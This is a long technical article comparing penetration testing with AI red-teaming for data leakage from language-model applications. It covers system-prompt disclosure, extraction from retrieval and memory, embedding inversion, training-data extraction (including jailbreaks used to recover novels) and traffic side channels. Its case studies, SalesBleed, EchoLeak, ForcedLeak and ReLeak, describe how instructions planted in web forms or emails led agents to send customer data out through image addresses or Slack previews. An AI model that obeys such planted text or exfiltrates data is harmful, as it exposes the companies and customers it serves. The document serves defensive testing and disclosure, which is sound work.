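Whether a disclosed system prompt is a vulnerability depends on what someone can do with it. SecureFlag rates the severity anywhere from informational to critical. Disclosure is only informational if the prompt just sets the assistant's tone and lists its topics, but it is a serious vulnerability if the prompt contains a working password for another service. The company then has to replace the password as well as remove it from the prompt.

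A prompt may also contain a rule, such as one that allows only managers to approve refunds. Disclosing the rule does little harm if the refund software enforces it. If only the model enforces it, the system is vulnerable even when nobody has seen the prompt, so making the prompt harder to extract would not fix the vulnerability.

Tool descriptions are harder to rate, because an attacker can learn from them which functions to target even if they contain no secret. Invicti says OWASP treats exposure as amplifying other risks, so a tester should report what the disclosed names and arguments made possible. This scale does not capture commercial loss. A company that spent months writing a prompt may object to a competitor copying it, even if the competitor gains no access to anything.

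A penetration tester can often ask the developer for the model's complete context instead of extracting it. Searching it for passwords, connection details and access rules takes little time and does not depend on how the model happens to respond. A red team would still try to extract the text through the product to learn how much effort that takes. It then has to compare the result with the real prompt.

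### Retrieved documents and memory

A retriever that ignores permissions can return documents that the user has no right to read. A different problem arises when every user may ask questions about a collection but nobody should be able to copy it. For example, a publisher might sell access to an assistant that answers questions about its textbooks, and lose sales if customers can reconstruct the books from the answers.

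Qi, Zhang and colleagues tested 25 randomly chosen custom GPTs and got all 25 to disclose text from their files within two queries. In a larger test, 100 queries recovered 41 per cent of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) and 3 per cent of a 1,569,000-word collection (about 47,000 words). The lower percentage does not mean the collection was much safer, since recovering a larger share would mainly take more queries.

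The researchers also had to show that the text came from the documents and not from the model's training. For their tests of open models, they built a collection from 1,165 Wikipedia articles created after 1 November 2023, which the models had probably never seen. The models still copied the articles closely. They copied more accurately from the Harry Potter novels, which they had probably seen in training. A test that uses only famous texts can therefore overstate what leaks from the collection.

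Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared six published attacks and four defences on four collections: medical questions and answers, company emails, Harry Potter and an encyclopedia of Pokémon. One of their measures is the number of different target documents the retriever returned, divided by the total number it returned, including repeats. Without a defence, the best attack averaged 60.9 per cent. Roughly three in five of the documents returned were therefore new to the attacker, which does not mean that the same share of the collection leaked.

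The distinction affects how effective the defences appear. One defence discards documents that are not similar enough to the question. It cut the best attack's score to 24.0 per cent, but the score of an attack that used ordinary-looking questions rose from 24.5 to 31.3 per cent. That score probably rose because discarding poor matches reduced the total by which the researchers divided, not because the attacker found more documents.

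Qi, Sahu and colleagues counted a query as successful only if another model judged the answer informative and the retriever had returned at least one target document. This criterion excludes refusals and many made-up answers. It doesn't show that the answer came from the document, because a model can say a good deal about Harry Potter without any retrieval. Planting a canary (a unique string) in the document would show whether it did.

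All the defences had gaps or drawbacks. A classifier that rejected suspicious questions stopped most attacks but not the one that used ordinary questions. Telling the model to summarise instead of quoting reduced copying, though a summary of a medical record can still contain the diagnosis. A very strict similarity requirement stopped almost all leakage but also prevented the retriever from finding many documents that honest users needed. A company can also limit how many different documents one account may retrieve in a day, which would slow an attacker whose questions each look innocent.

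An agent's memory can leak in similar ways. Some agents store earlier requests and their solutions as examples for later tasks. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) reports that an attacker could extract private information from these records. The amount leaked depended heavily on how the developer had configured the memory.

Giving each user a separate memory does not control what the agent sends to its tools. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack through an external tool that recovered up to 80 per cent of stored records despite such isolation. The attack recovered 47 per cent when the user's requests triggered it only 20 times. In deployments with several users, it could also link records to particular people through the tool's login.

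A tester can check whether an assistant leaks stored memories to connected tools by saving a canary in one user's memory, connecting a harmless test tool and inspecting every request the tool receives. Chat answers alone would not reveal the leak. Developers can reduce this exposure by sending each tool only the fields it needs and deleting memories that no longer serve a purpose.

### Stored embeddings

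Software can use an embedding to reconstruct the passage it came from, because the embedding has to preserve much of the passage's meaning for search to work. Companies sometimes store embeddings in place of text in the mistaken belief that nobody can read a list of numbers. In 2023, Morris and colleagues showed that their inversion method, vec2text, could in its best setting recover 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly.

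In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied vec2text to two commercial embedding models and an older open one. They used 800 short texts in each of five categories and ignored capitalization when counting exact matches. The two categories of user instructions below show how much the results varied between models.

| Embedding model | General instructions recovered exactly | Health-related instructions recovered exactly |
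|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base (open) | 11.1% | 14.8% |

The higher rates for health do not show that medical records are easier to recover. The texts were instructions and questions on health topics, many of which probably began with the same few phrases. They were also only 60 to 80 characters long, while a chunk in a document index often runs to several paragraphs. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often names or numbers survived. However, a reconstruction that misses an exact match by one word could still reveal an illness.

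The attacker does not need the original text or the inner workings of the embedding model. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), the published methods all require either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. Anyone can buy access to a commercial embedding model. Training the software for each commercial model took Elaasar and Lopes about 60 hours on five graphics processors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) removed the need for separate training and still recovered the main meaning of texts.

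Many vector databases store the original passage beside its embedding, so a thief who gets in can often read it directly. A penetration tester should check for stored passages first. If the database holds only embeddings, the tester can plant a sentence and reconstruct it from its embedding, which shows the risk without reconstructing anyone's records. The company should give embeddings the same access rules as the documents and delete both together. Adding noise to the embeddings makes the text harder to reconstruct but can make search less accurate.

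### Training data

Memorisation means that a model's parameters encode particular passages from its training data, so that the model assigns them a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce those passages. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers give the model 50 tokens from a training text and check whether it produces the next 50.

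The probability of producing all 50 tokens is the product of their individual probabilities:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, *P* is about 61 per cent. At 0.9 it is about 0.5 per cent, so a single trial would very probably fail, but someone who tried 500 times would have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.5, *P* is less than one in a million billion. A long exact match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, unless the passage is a list, a legal formula or something else that is easy to predict.

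*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews research that found that larger models memorise more, and that all models memorise text more readily if it appears many times in the training data. The repeated text may be a popular quotation or an email signature that a website copied onto thousands of pages.

Developers train chatbots to answer people, so a chatbot often will not continue a passage it is given, and for a time this made memorisation hard to test. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues found that an unrelated, repetitive request could make ChatGPT output training text word for word. Because OpenAI had not published the training data, the researchers counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used.

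In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied only a short opening passage from each book. Two of the models refused at first, so they used a jailbreak on those two. The table gives the best single run for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the novel recovered |
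|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, so chance resemblance cannot explain these results. They used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by these results. Most of their runs on the eleven books still in copyright recovered no more than 10 per cent of the text. Some of the four companies' systems were still vulnerable when the researchers checked in December 2025. Newer models have since replaced the versions tested.

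Harry Potter is a poor proxy for private data because copies and quotations of it appear all over the web, while a medical complaint on an old forum may appear only once. The results show that safeguards on commercial models did not reliably prevent extraction, but they give little indication of how often a model would disclose the complaint. Such disclosure is still possible, since earlier experiments extracted some rare and sensitive passages.

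*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model will repeat almost any text that a user includes in the request, so researchers who test only training data could mistake copying for the extraction of memorised text. The paper recommends running the same test on similar text that was not in the model's training data. If the model reproduces both equally well, the test has not detected memorisation.

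A company that trains a model on its own records can plan this comparison before training. It can plant some canaries once and others 10 or 100 times, and keep others out of the training data. After training, the team checks whether the model assigns higher probability to the planted canaries than to the unused ones. A difference that appears only at 100 repetitions suggests that removing duplicates would greatly reduce memorisation. However, the canaries are random references, and a model may memorise them at a different rate from ordinary sentences.

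Output filters can block known passages, but the passages remain in the model. Access rules can't restrict individual passages inside a model, so if a company trains one model on every department's files, anyone who can use it might obtain text from any department. Records that only some employees may see therefore belong in a document store that checks permissions, not in the training data.

### Membership inference

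Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, without necessarily recovering its contents. Confirming that it was can itself cause harm. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain illness, proof that someone's record was included would reveal that person's diagnosis.

The strongest methods compare the target model with many reference models that the attacker trains, some with the record and some without it. If the target predicts the record about as well as the models trained on it, the attacker concludes that the target was probably trained on it too. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to test how well this could work.

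They measured success by AUC, the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen training record a higher score than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For models trained in the usual way, which saw each record once, AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. In one comparison, training twice on half as much data raised AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

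A test that beats guessing can still be useless for judging one record. If a test flags 10 per cent of training records and 2 per cent of others, an attacker who applies it to 100,000 records, of which 1,000 were in the training data, would flag 100 correctly and 1,980 wrongly. Fewer than 5 per cent of the flags would be right.

Published success rates can also be misleading. Some researchers used texts written before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members, and reported an AUC of around 0.8. Their tests may have detected the texts' dates, since newer articles mention newer events and use newer words. Hayes and colleagues note that many of the same methods barely beat guessing when researchers remove this difference. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) provides a benchmark that matches the two groups for date, quality and vocabulary, and an unmatched version for seeing how a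 method responds to such differences.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between successful membership inference and extraction, so testing for one does not replace testing for the other. A model may still repeat a record whose membership the team failed to detect. Training the reference models would usually cost too much for an outsider attacking a large commercial model. Membership inference is more useful to a developer, who has the training data and can check whether a model fine-tuned on a small, sensitive collection reveals whose records the collection contains.

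### Logs and databases around the model

An application's logs often contain more than the user saw. A record of one request to the company assistant may include the full system prompt, every retrieved passage and the results of each tool call. Developers, support staff and an outside monitoring vendor may have access to it. A contract deleted from the company's shared drive can remain in the logs for months.

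The detailed logs that the NCSC recommends for spotting prompt injection also hold a second copy of any sensitive data that passed through the assistant. The developer can remove passwords and personal details before writing the log, keep the full text for only a few days and let only the people who investigate incidents read it.

To check these measures, a tester can type a canary into the chat and then search for it in the logs, error reports, usage statistics and backups. The tester should also check which staff accounts can read it, and search again after the promised deletion date. An attacker may also reach chat histories through an ordinary API flaw, as at McHire. A red team would also ask whether the company or its model provider trains later models on these conversations, since those models could repeat one user's private question in an answer to another user.

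### Routes out of the application

In the simplest leak, the user asks for information and the model includes it in the answer. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page or document usually cannot see the answer, so they need another way to get the information out.

Links and images can leak data. A web address can carry information in its text, and the site's operator receives that text when someone opens the link. Images are more dangerous because many chat windows fetch them as soon as the answer appears, without a click, and the user may notice only a blank space. Some messaging programs also open links automatically to prepare a preview. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 list now includes this kind of automatic fetching under improper output handling. Developers can block these leaks by displaying images only from approved sites and showing the full address of any link before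 it opens.

Tool calls can also expose data, since an agent may send an email, comment on a public project or put private details into a web search. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, describes how hostile text could lead an agent to reveal stored memories by visiting a website. It also cites a study in which MCP servers themselves acted as trojans, programs that appear useful but do something harmful. Restricting recipients, as with the company assistant's mail tool, limits where an agent can send data.

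A tester who reads only the chat window would miss most of these leaks. It is better to record all traffic that leaves the browser and the tools during the test and search it for a canary, including encoded versions. For a penetration tester, the best evidence is a canary arriving at a server the tester controls. If the model writes a dangerous image address but the browser refuses to fetch it, normally only a red team would count that as a failure.

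### Timing and traffic

Information can also leak through response times. Many model providers use prompt caching, which saves part of the computation for a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins the same way, so the later response starts sooner. If different customers share a cache, one customer can send a prompt, time the response and learn whether someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

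*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. The researchers used long prompts of random letters, which nobody else would have sent. They sent a prompt from one account, sent another that began the same way from a second account, and compared the second prompt's response times with those for entirely new prompts. They reported caching only if chance would produce so large a difference less than once in 100 million tests.

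The researchers detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, shared at least one model's cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI did this for an embedding model, but its chat model shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as its documentation stated. After the researchers reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

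The practical danger was limited. Gu and colleagues could test a guess about another customer's prompt, but they could not recover an unknown prompt piece by piece, because one wrong token breaks the match and each guess enters the cache, which interferes with later measurements. Short prompts also produced timing differences too small to detect reliably. The risk is greater if many customers use the same template and the attacker only has to guess a name. Giving each user a separate cache removes the leak between users and keeps much of the benefit of caching. A penetration tester can check for sharing with two accounts and random prompts, without learning anything about other customers.

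Encrypted traffic also reveals some information. Most chat applications stream answers a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. Someone who controls a Wi-Fi network or works for an internet provider can record this pattern. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether the pattern was enough to identify the subject of a conversation.

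"Whisper Leak" tested whether an eavesdropper could identify the subject of an encrypted chatbot conversation from the size and timing of its packets. The researchers repeatedly asked 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and mixed in about 11,700 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic. For 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 per cent of these conversations without any false alarms, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the subject.

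That projection goes well beyond the test data. For four of the 17 models, projected precision (the share of alarms that are correct) fell from 100 to 10.5 per cent when the classifier had to find half the target conversations. A single false alarm among roughly 2,300 unrelated conversations would produce that drop, so the test sets were probably about that size. Finding no false alarms among 2,300 conversations does not rule out a rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, a classifier that found a fifth of the target conversations would raise about 50 false alarms for every correct one. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative interpretation. The experiment shows that the traffic carries information about the subject, but not that mass surveillance would be this accurate.

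OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

OpenAI and Microsoft add random text to each piece of the answer to disguise its length. In a test on one model, this reduced the classifier's overall score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining risk is probably not practical to exploit with current methods, although a better classifier could change that. Sending several tokens together worked well for most of the models they tried. Adding fake packets helped somewhat but doubled or tripled the traffic.

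Other features that speed up models can leak information too. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* collects several examples, including a study of speculative decoding, in which a system guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them. The researchers watched the traffic to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. At a setting that made answers fairly predictable, they were more than 75 per cent accurate on all four systems. With more varied answers, accuracy on one system fell to 24 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for random guessing.

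A company cannot fix these leaks in its provider's systems, but it can record the traffic from its own test accounts and check whether packet sizes vary with the length of the words. If they do, an application that handles medical or legal questions can wait for the complete answer before sending it. The user no longer sees the answer appear word by word, and an eavesdropper learns little more than its total length and how long it took.

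## One published attack chain seen by both disciplines

The four techniques can also be steps in a single attack. In September 2026 Zenity Labs, the research team at the agent security company Zenity, published one called SalesBleed. It affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with a company's customer records.

*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes an attack that began at a public web form. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns each form submission into a lead, a record of a possible customer, and an outsider could hide instructions in a submission. When an employee later asked an agent to deal with the lead, the agent followed the instructions, looked up other customer records and put the results into a web address that led to the attacker. Salesforce's Trusted URLs control, which redacts addresses on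 unapproved sites, failed to remove this address, and the data left the company without the employee clicking anything.

Zenity reported the weaknesses to Salesforce on 1 June 2026. Poireault says that Salesforce resolved the issues by fixing the Trusted URLs flaw on 18 August. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) says the repair took longer because the attack could also use the messaging service Slack. Zenity confirmed the Trusted URLs fix on 19 August, a first Slack fix on 20 August and the repair of the whole chain by 21 September, 112 days after its report. It published the findings on 24 September.

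三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, found no public evidence that anyone had used the attack on a real company and noted that SalesBleed has no CVE number. Counts of prompt injections based on CVE records would therefore miss it, which supports the suspicion that such records understate the problem.

### The public form

The form accepts text from strangers by design, so the attacker did not have to break in. This link belongs to indirect prompt injection.

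A penetration tester would normally submit database commands and browser scripts through the form to check that Salesforce stores and displays them safely. The form could pass those tests and still let this attack begin, because a paragraph addressed to an AI agent is valid text. To find the problem, the tester has to trace the record past the database and show that an anonymous visitor's words can reach an agent with access to internal data.

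An AI red team would measure how often normal work brings the planted record into the agent's context. A request to summarise today's leads would probably retrieve it, but a question about an old client might not. Antipov points out that the record stayed in the Leads table, so every new request about that lead gave the attack another chance.

A company could break the chain here by having a person review each submission before an agent reads it, though this would remove much of the benefit of automation. Shorter form fields would leave less room for an attacker's instructions, but a company may want customers to explain what they need, and short instructions can also work.

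### The hidden instructions

At the next link, the model treated the stranger's text as part of its task.

A penetration tester's evidence should include the agent's log, to show that the planted text, rather than the employee's request, made the agent look up the other records. An AI red team would repeat the test with different wordings, employee requests and model versions to find the attack success rate. Poireault's and Antipov's accounts show that the SalesBleed attack worked, but neither gives a success rate.

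PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* shows what the missing measurement might look like. The benchmark gives models long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and counts how often an attack achieves a defined objective, such as stealing data. PromptArmor sells security services and presents the benchmark's high attack success rates as an advantage, so the results tell us more about strong attacks than typical ones.

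Fixes aimed at the model, such as marking the lead as outside text, could lower the attack's success rate but would not guarantee that the attack stops at this step.

### The customer records

The attack also required the agent to have access to valuable data, which makes access control testing relevant. According to 三村, the part of Agentforce that handled general CRM (customer relationship management) work in Zenity's test environment could read the Accounts table as well as Leads. The demonstration extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. Zenity said in its report, which Poireault quotes, that an attacker could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could reach.

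Accounts differ on whose rights the agent used. Antipov says it stayed within the rights of the employee making the request, while 三村 refers to legitimate permissions granted to the agent itself. A penetration tester could settle this by signing in as an employee who may read leads but not accounts, then asking the agent to process the planted lead. If account data appeared, the agent would be giving employees access they should not have, and the company would need to correct the permissions.

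If no account data appeared, the tester might conclude that access control worked. But an employee who could read both tables would still be exposed, because the server would correctly accept every lookup, as Atlassian's did. An AI red team could plant fake accounts, count how many the agent collects, and check whether it goes on to access data unrelated to the lead.

Least privilege would limit the data loss. An agent that summarises one lead does not need to read every account. It may need to know whether the lead's company is already a customer, but ordinary code could check this and return only yes or no. The restricted agent could still follow the planted text, but it would have little data to send.

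### The outbound channel

With Trusted URLs, a company lists the sites that may appear in an agent's output, and Salesforce removes links and images that lead elsewhere. Antipov reports that the check parsed some kinds of addresses incorrectly. An image with such an address could therefore reach the employee's browser, which sent the data to the attacker when it tried to load the image. The leak is data exposure, and its cause, unsafe handling of model output, falls under API exploitation.

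A penetration tester can examine this link without using the model, by supplying addresses directly to the check and comparing its decisions with where a browser would connect. A mismatch is a software bug that will normally recur every time, so the tester doesn't need to estimate a success rate.

A tester who recorded only page requests could also miss the leak. Poireault describes the method as DNS-based. DNS, the domain name system, translates a site's name into a numerical address, and the name being looked up can itself carry data. Antipov adds that the data had sometimes already left when Agentforce notified the employee that it had blocked the content. A tester who relied on that message would have wrongly recorded a pass. To see whether data had left, the tester could check the logs of an outside server they control.

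An AI red team would measure how often the model writes a working address with the right data in it. The model may omit the image or garble a customer's name, which makes the attack less reliable. The team could not tell from these results whether the finished product removes the address.

Repairing the check breaks the chain at this point. A company could go further and block all outside images in its agents' answers, though it would lose some useful pictures. PromptArmor had pointed out that redacting addresses covers only one channel and that an agent's tool calls need other defences, such as human approval. SalesBleed's use of Slack illustrates this problem.

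### Slack messages

Data could also leak through Slack's automatic link previews. Antipov describes how the agent could put customer data into a link, so that Slack sent the data to the attacker as soon as the message appeared. Recording the employee's browser traffic might not reveal this leak, because Slack's own systems can request the link.

ShadowLeak, an earlier attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, posed a similar problem. The service sent the request that carried a user's email data to the attacker, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might have no record of it.

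Through its Slack connection, Agentforce could also reply in a discussion without the employee's confirmation and without making clear who had started the action. So an outsider could use a planted lead to post a phishing message inside the company, where colleagues might trust it because it came from their own agent. A test that looked only for stolen records would miss this attack, because it doesn't require any customer data to leave the company.

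A penetration tester would check whether a form submission can trigger an internal post, and under whose name it appears. An AI red team would measure how often the agent posts and, with the company's permission, how many employees believe the message. Salesforce's fix identifies who initiated a post and, by default, requires the user to confirm risky Slack actions.

Salesforce had made a similar change a year earlier. Its *Security Advisories* for August 2025 describe new confirmation requirements, meant to reduce the risk of prompt injection, for eight Agentforce actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. Replying in Slack was not among the eight. To find such gaps, a tester can list every action that sends or changes something and check whether each one requires approval.

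### Testing only half the chain

An AI red team might test the model behind such an agent with a planted lead and simulated tools, and find that it tries to send out customer data in 12 of 100 runs. This is a real weakness, but the simulation has no Trusted URLs check, browser or Slack connection. In SalesBleed, Trusted URLs did not stop the data from leaving, though developers shown the red team's result might reasonably have replied that it would.

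A conventional penetration tester might examine the same product and find that the form handles scripts safely, the server enforces each employee's role, and Trusted URLs removes an ordinary link to an unapproved site. Unless the tester submits text meant for the model, the agent won't combine its permitted actions into an attack. The tester would have no particular reason to examine the address check more closely.

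To connect the findings, testers have to run the whole chain in a test account, with a planted lead, fake customer records and an outside server to receive the records. If nothing arrives, they should check which link stopped the attack. The model may have ignored the text this time, or the address check may have worked, which would justify much more confidence.

A buyer can check whether an earlier test covered this attack chain. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2025) gives customers an attestation of a vulnerability test of Agentforce with a reporting start date of 13 October 2025. It describes the tests and their scope but not the findings. Such a document is most useful for checking whether the scope includes text planted in customer records and the route an agent's answer takes afterwards.

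### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, an attack on a different company's product, had much the same structure. The research team Aim Labs discovered it in January 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May. Aim Labs published the research on 11 June, the same day the advisory CVE-2025-32711 appeared. Microsoft said it knew of no customers attacked this way.

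The attacker only had to send an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the email could enter the context along with internal documents, and Copilot then put confidential information into the address of an image. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three defences that failed. A classifier missed the email's instructions because they read like a normal request to the recipient. A filter for outside links missed one way of writing them. A browser policy blocked images from unapproved sites, but a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list could fetch the attacker's address itself.

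All three defences were outside the model that answered the employee. The last failure resembles server-side request forgery. A penetration tester who knew that technique might have noticed the Teams service, but would still have needed an email containing a prompt injection to show that confidential data could pass through it.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack chain against Copilot that predates EchoLeak. A researcher disclosed it to Microsoft in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. A malicious email led Copilot to collect information from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the user had to click. EchoLeak's advance was that it needed no click. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production AI system, which is too broad given the earlier chain. Researchers demonstrated both attacks, and neither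 has any known victims.

Reddy and Gujral also list which defences should stop which steps, though they ran no experiments. They write that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects, but their table lists the same restriction as failing to prevent the leak. The text is more convincing, because an email that never enters the context cannot instruct the model. However, the restriction could also block legitimate requests, such as an employee's question that requires both a supplier's email and an internal file.

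### The conditions that recur

EchoLeak and SalesBleed both depended on an agent that read text from an outsider, had access to sensitive data, and could cause information to leave the company. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison calls a similar attack a classic case of the "lethal trifecta", his name for this combination. The attacker needs the outside text to instruct the agent, the sensitive access to have much to steal, and the outbound channel to get the data out of the employee's chat window.

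Breaking the combination prevents this kind of theft, but not every harm from injected text. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration in which Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury, used planted customer records to make Salesforce Einstein redirect customer contacts through an attacker's domain. That attack depended on permission to change records, so filtering the agent's answers would be the wrong way to stop it.

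ForcedLeak, the attack Willison was discussing, also used Agentforce and Web-to-Lead. The security company Noma reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). Salesforce responded by enforcing Trusted URLs (The Hacker News, 2025). SalesBleed then bypassed this control, which had closed ForcedLeak's route.

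Copilot has a similar history. In June 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw that could have allowed data theft with one click. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced that the security company Cato Networks had found three more attacks that needed no click. Each began with an email that the victim did not have to open.

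The three ReLeak attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. In the image attack, the request passed through Microsoft's search engine Bing, much as EchoLeak had used Teams, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). The code ran in an environment documented as having no outbound access, but that restriction did not hold, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft completed its patches on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

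| Attack | Untrusted input | Outbound channel | Reported repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Image fetched through Microsoft Teams | Filtering of links and images in outside content, and options to restrict its use |
| ForcedLeak | Public form | Image | Enforcement of Trusted URLs |
| SalesBleed | Public form | Image or Slack preview | Corrected Trusted URLs check, with attribution and confirmation in Slack |
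| ReLeak | Email | Image, saved file link or code | Three patches |

Salesforce's reported fixes for SalesBleed address the outbound channel and the agent's freedom to post in Slack. Microsoft's reported changes after EchoLeak mainly affect incoming content, and may also reduce Copilot's use of outside messages if a company chooses that option. None of the published accounts describes retraining a model for either fix, or reducing the customer records that Agentforce could read. The vendors may have made other changes without announcing them.

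### What the fixes prove

Zenity retested SalesBleed and confirmed that each part of the published chain no longer works, which is better evidence than a vendor's announcement alone. The retest doesn't show that the agent now ignores instructions in a lead, or that every other outbound route is closed.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers who found ReLeak concluded that "too little progress has been made" since their earlier discovery. The new attacks show that the conditions for such attacks survived the EchoLeak fix, but they are a poor measure of progress. Researchers keep returning to widely used products with known weaknesses and publish the attempts that succeed, so an attack may have become much harder to find even though a skilled team eventually found another. Cato also sells protection for AI systems, which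 gives it a commercial interest in the conclusion that progress has been slow.

Repairing more than one link limits the damage if a new flaw is found in one of them. In an invented example, a planted lead makes an agent try to send out account data in 20 per cent of runs, and a flaw in the address check lets every attempt through. Repairing the check stops all leaks by that route, while only training the model to obey the planted instructions less often, in 2 per cent of runs, would leave a 2 per cent leak rate. If someone later finds an equally serious flaw in the check, a company that repaired only the check would again leak in 20 per cent of runs. A company that had also trained the model would leak in 2 per cent, and one that had also removed the agent's access to accounts would have no account data to leak.

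The retest should therefore include more than the original attack. In an isolated copy of the system with fake records, the team can switch off the address check and count how often the agent still tries to send account data. If it does so in 20 per cent of runs, the repaired check is almost the only thing preventing the leak. The company can then decide whether to reduce the agent's access before someone finds another bypass.

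## Measuring, rating and reporting findings

A missing permission check and an agent that tries to leak data in 20 per cent of runs need different kinds of evidence. Ordinary code normally responds to the same request in the same way. If a tester signs in as one employee, requests a colleague's salary record and receives it, a copy of the request and response proves the flaw exists. The tester may repeat the request once to rule out a temporary fault, such as a server that had not finished loading its rules, but further repeats would add nothing.

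A language model's answers vary, so one successful attack shows only that a behaviour is possible. The behaviour might occur in half of all conversations or in one in a million. A report therefore needs the attack success rate and the number of attempts and successes. "Ten successes in 200 attempts" is more useful to a developer than "5 per cent", which could also come from one success in 20.

The rate applies to only one configuration. The report should describe that configuration in full, including the exact model version, the setting that controls randomness and the dates of the test. If the provider replaces the model halfway through, the earlier and later runs measure different systems, and the team should not combine their results.

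### What repeated trials can show

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. After 60 attempts it is about 95 per cent. A defence that fails 5 per cent of the time may be tolerable if an attacker gets only one try, but it is poor protection against someone who can send another email every day.

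The same calculation helps when nothing succeeds. Suppose an attack fails in all 100 trials. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the true rate at which 100 failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.03

A test with no successes in 100 trials is still compatible with a true success rate of about 3 per cent, at which an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 46 per cent chance of getting through. When no trial succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the true rate at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 trials without a success.

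These figures are wrong if the attempts are not independent. With randomness switched off, a model may give nearly the same answer every time, so 100 identical runs provide little more information than one. A hundred rewordings of one idea may all fail because the same filter recognises the idea. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better on later attempts, but a company that suspends accounts after five failures will prevent further attempts.

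Averaging success rates across scenarios can also make the formula's predictions wrong. If an attack always works in half the scenarios and never in the other half, the average rate is 50 per cent. The formula would predict almost certain success within ten attempts, but in half the scenarios the attack would fail every time.

### The agent-hijacking evaluation

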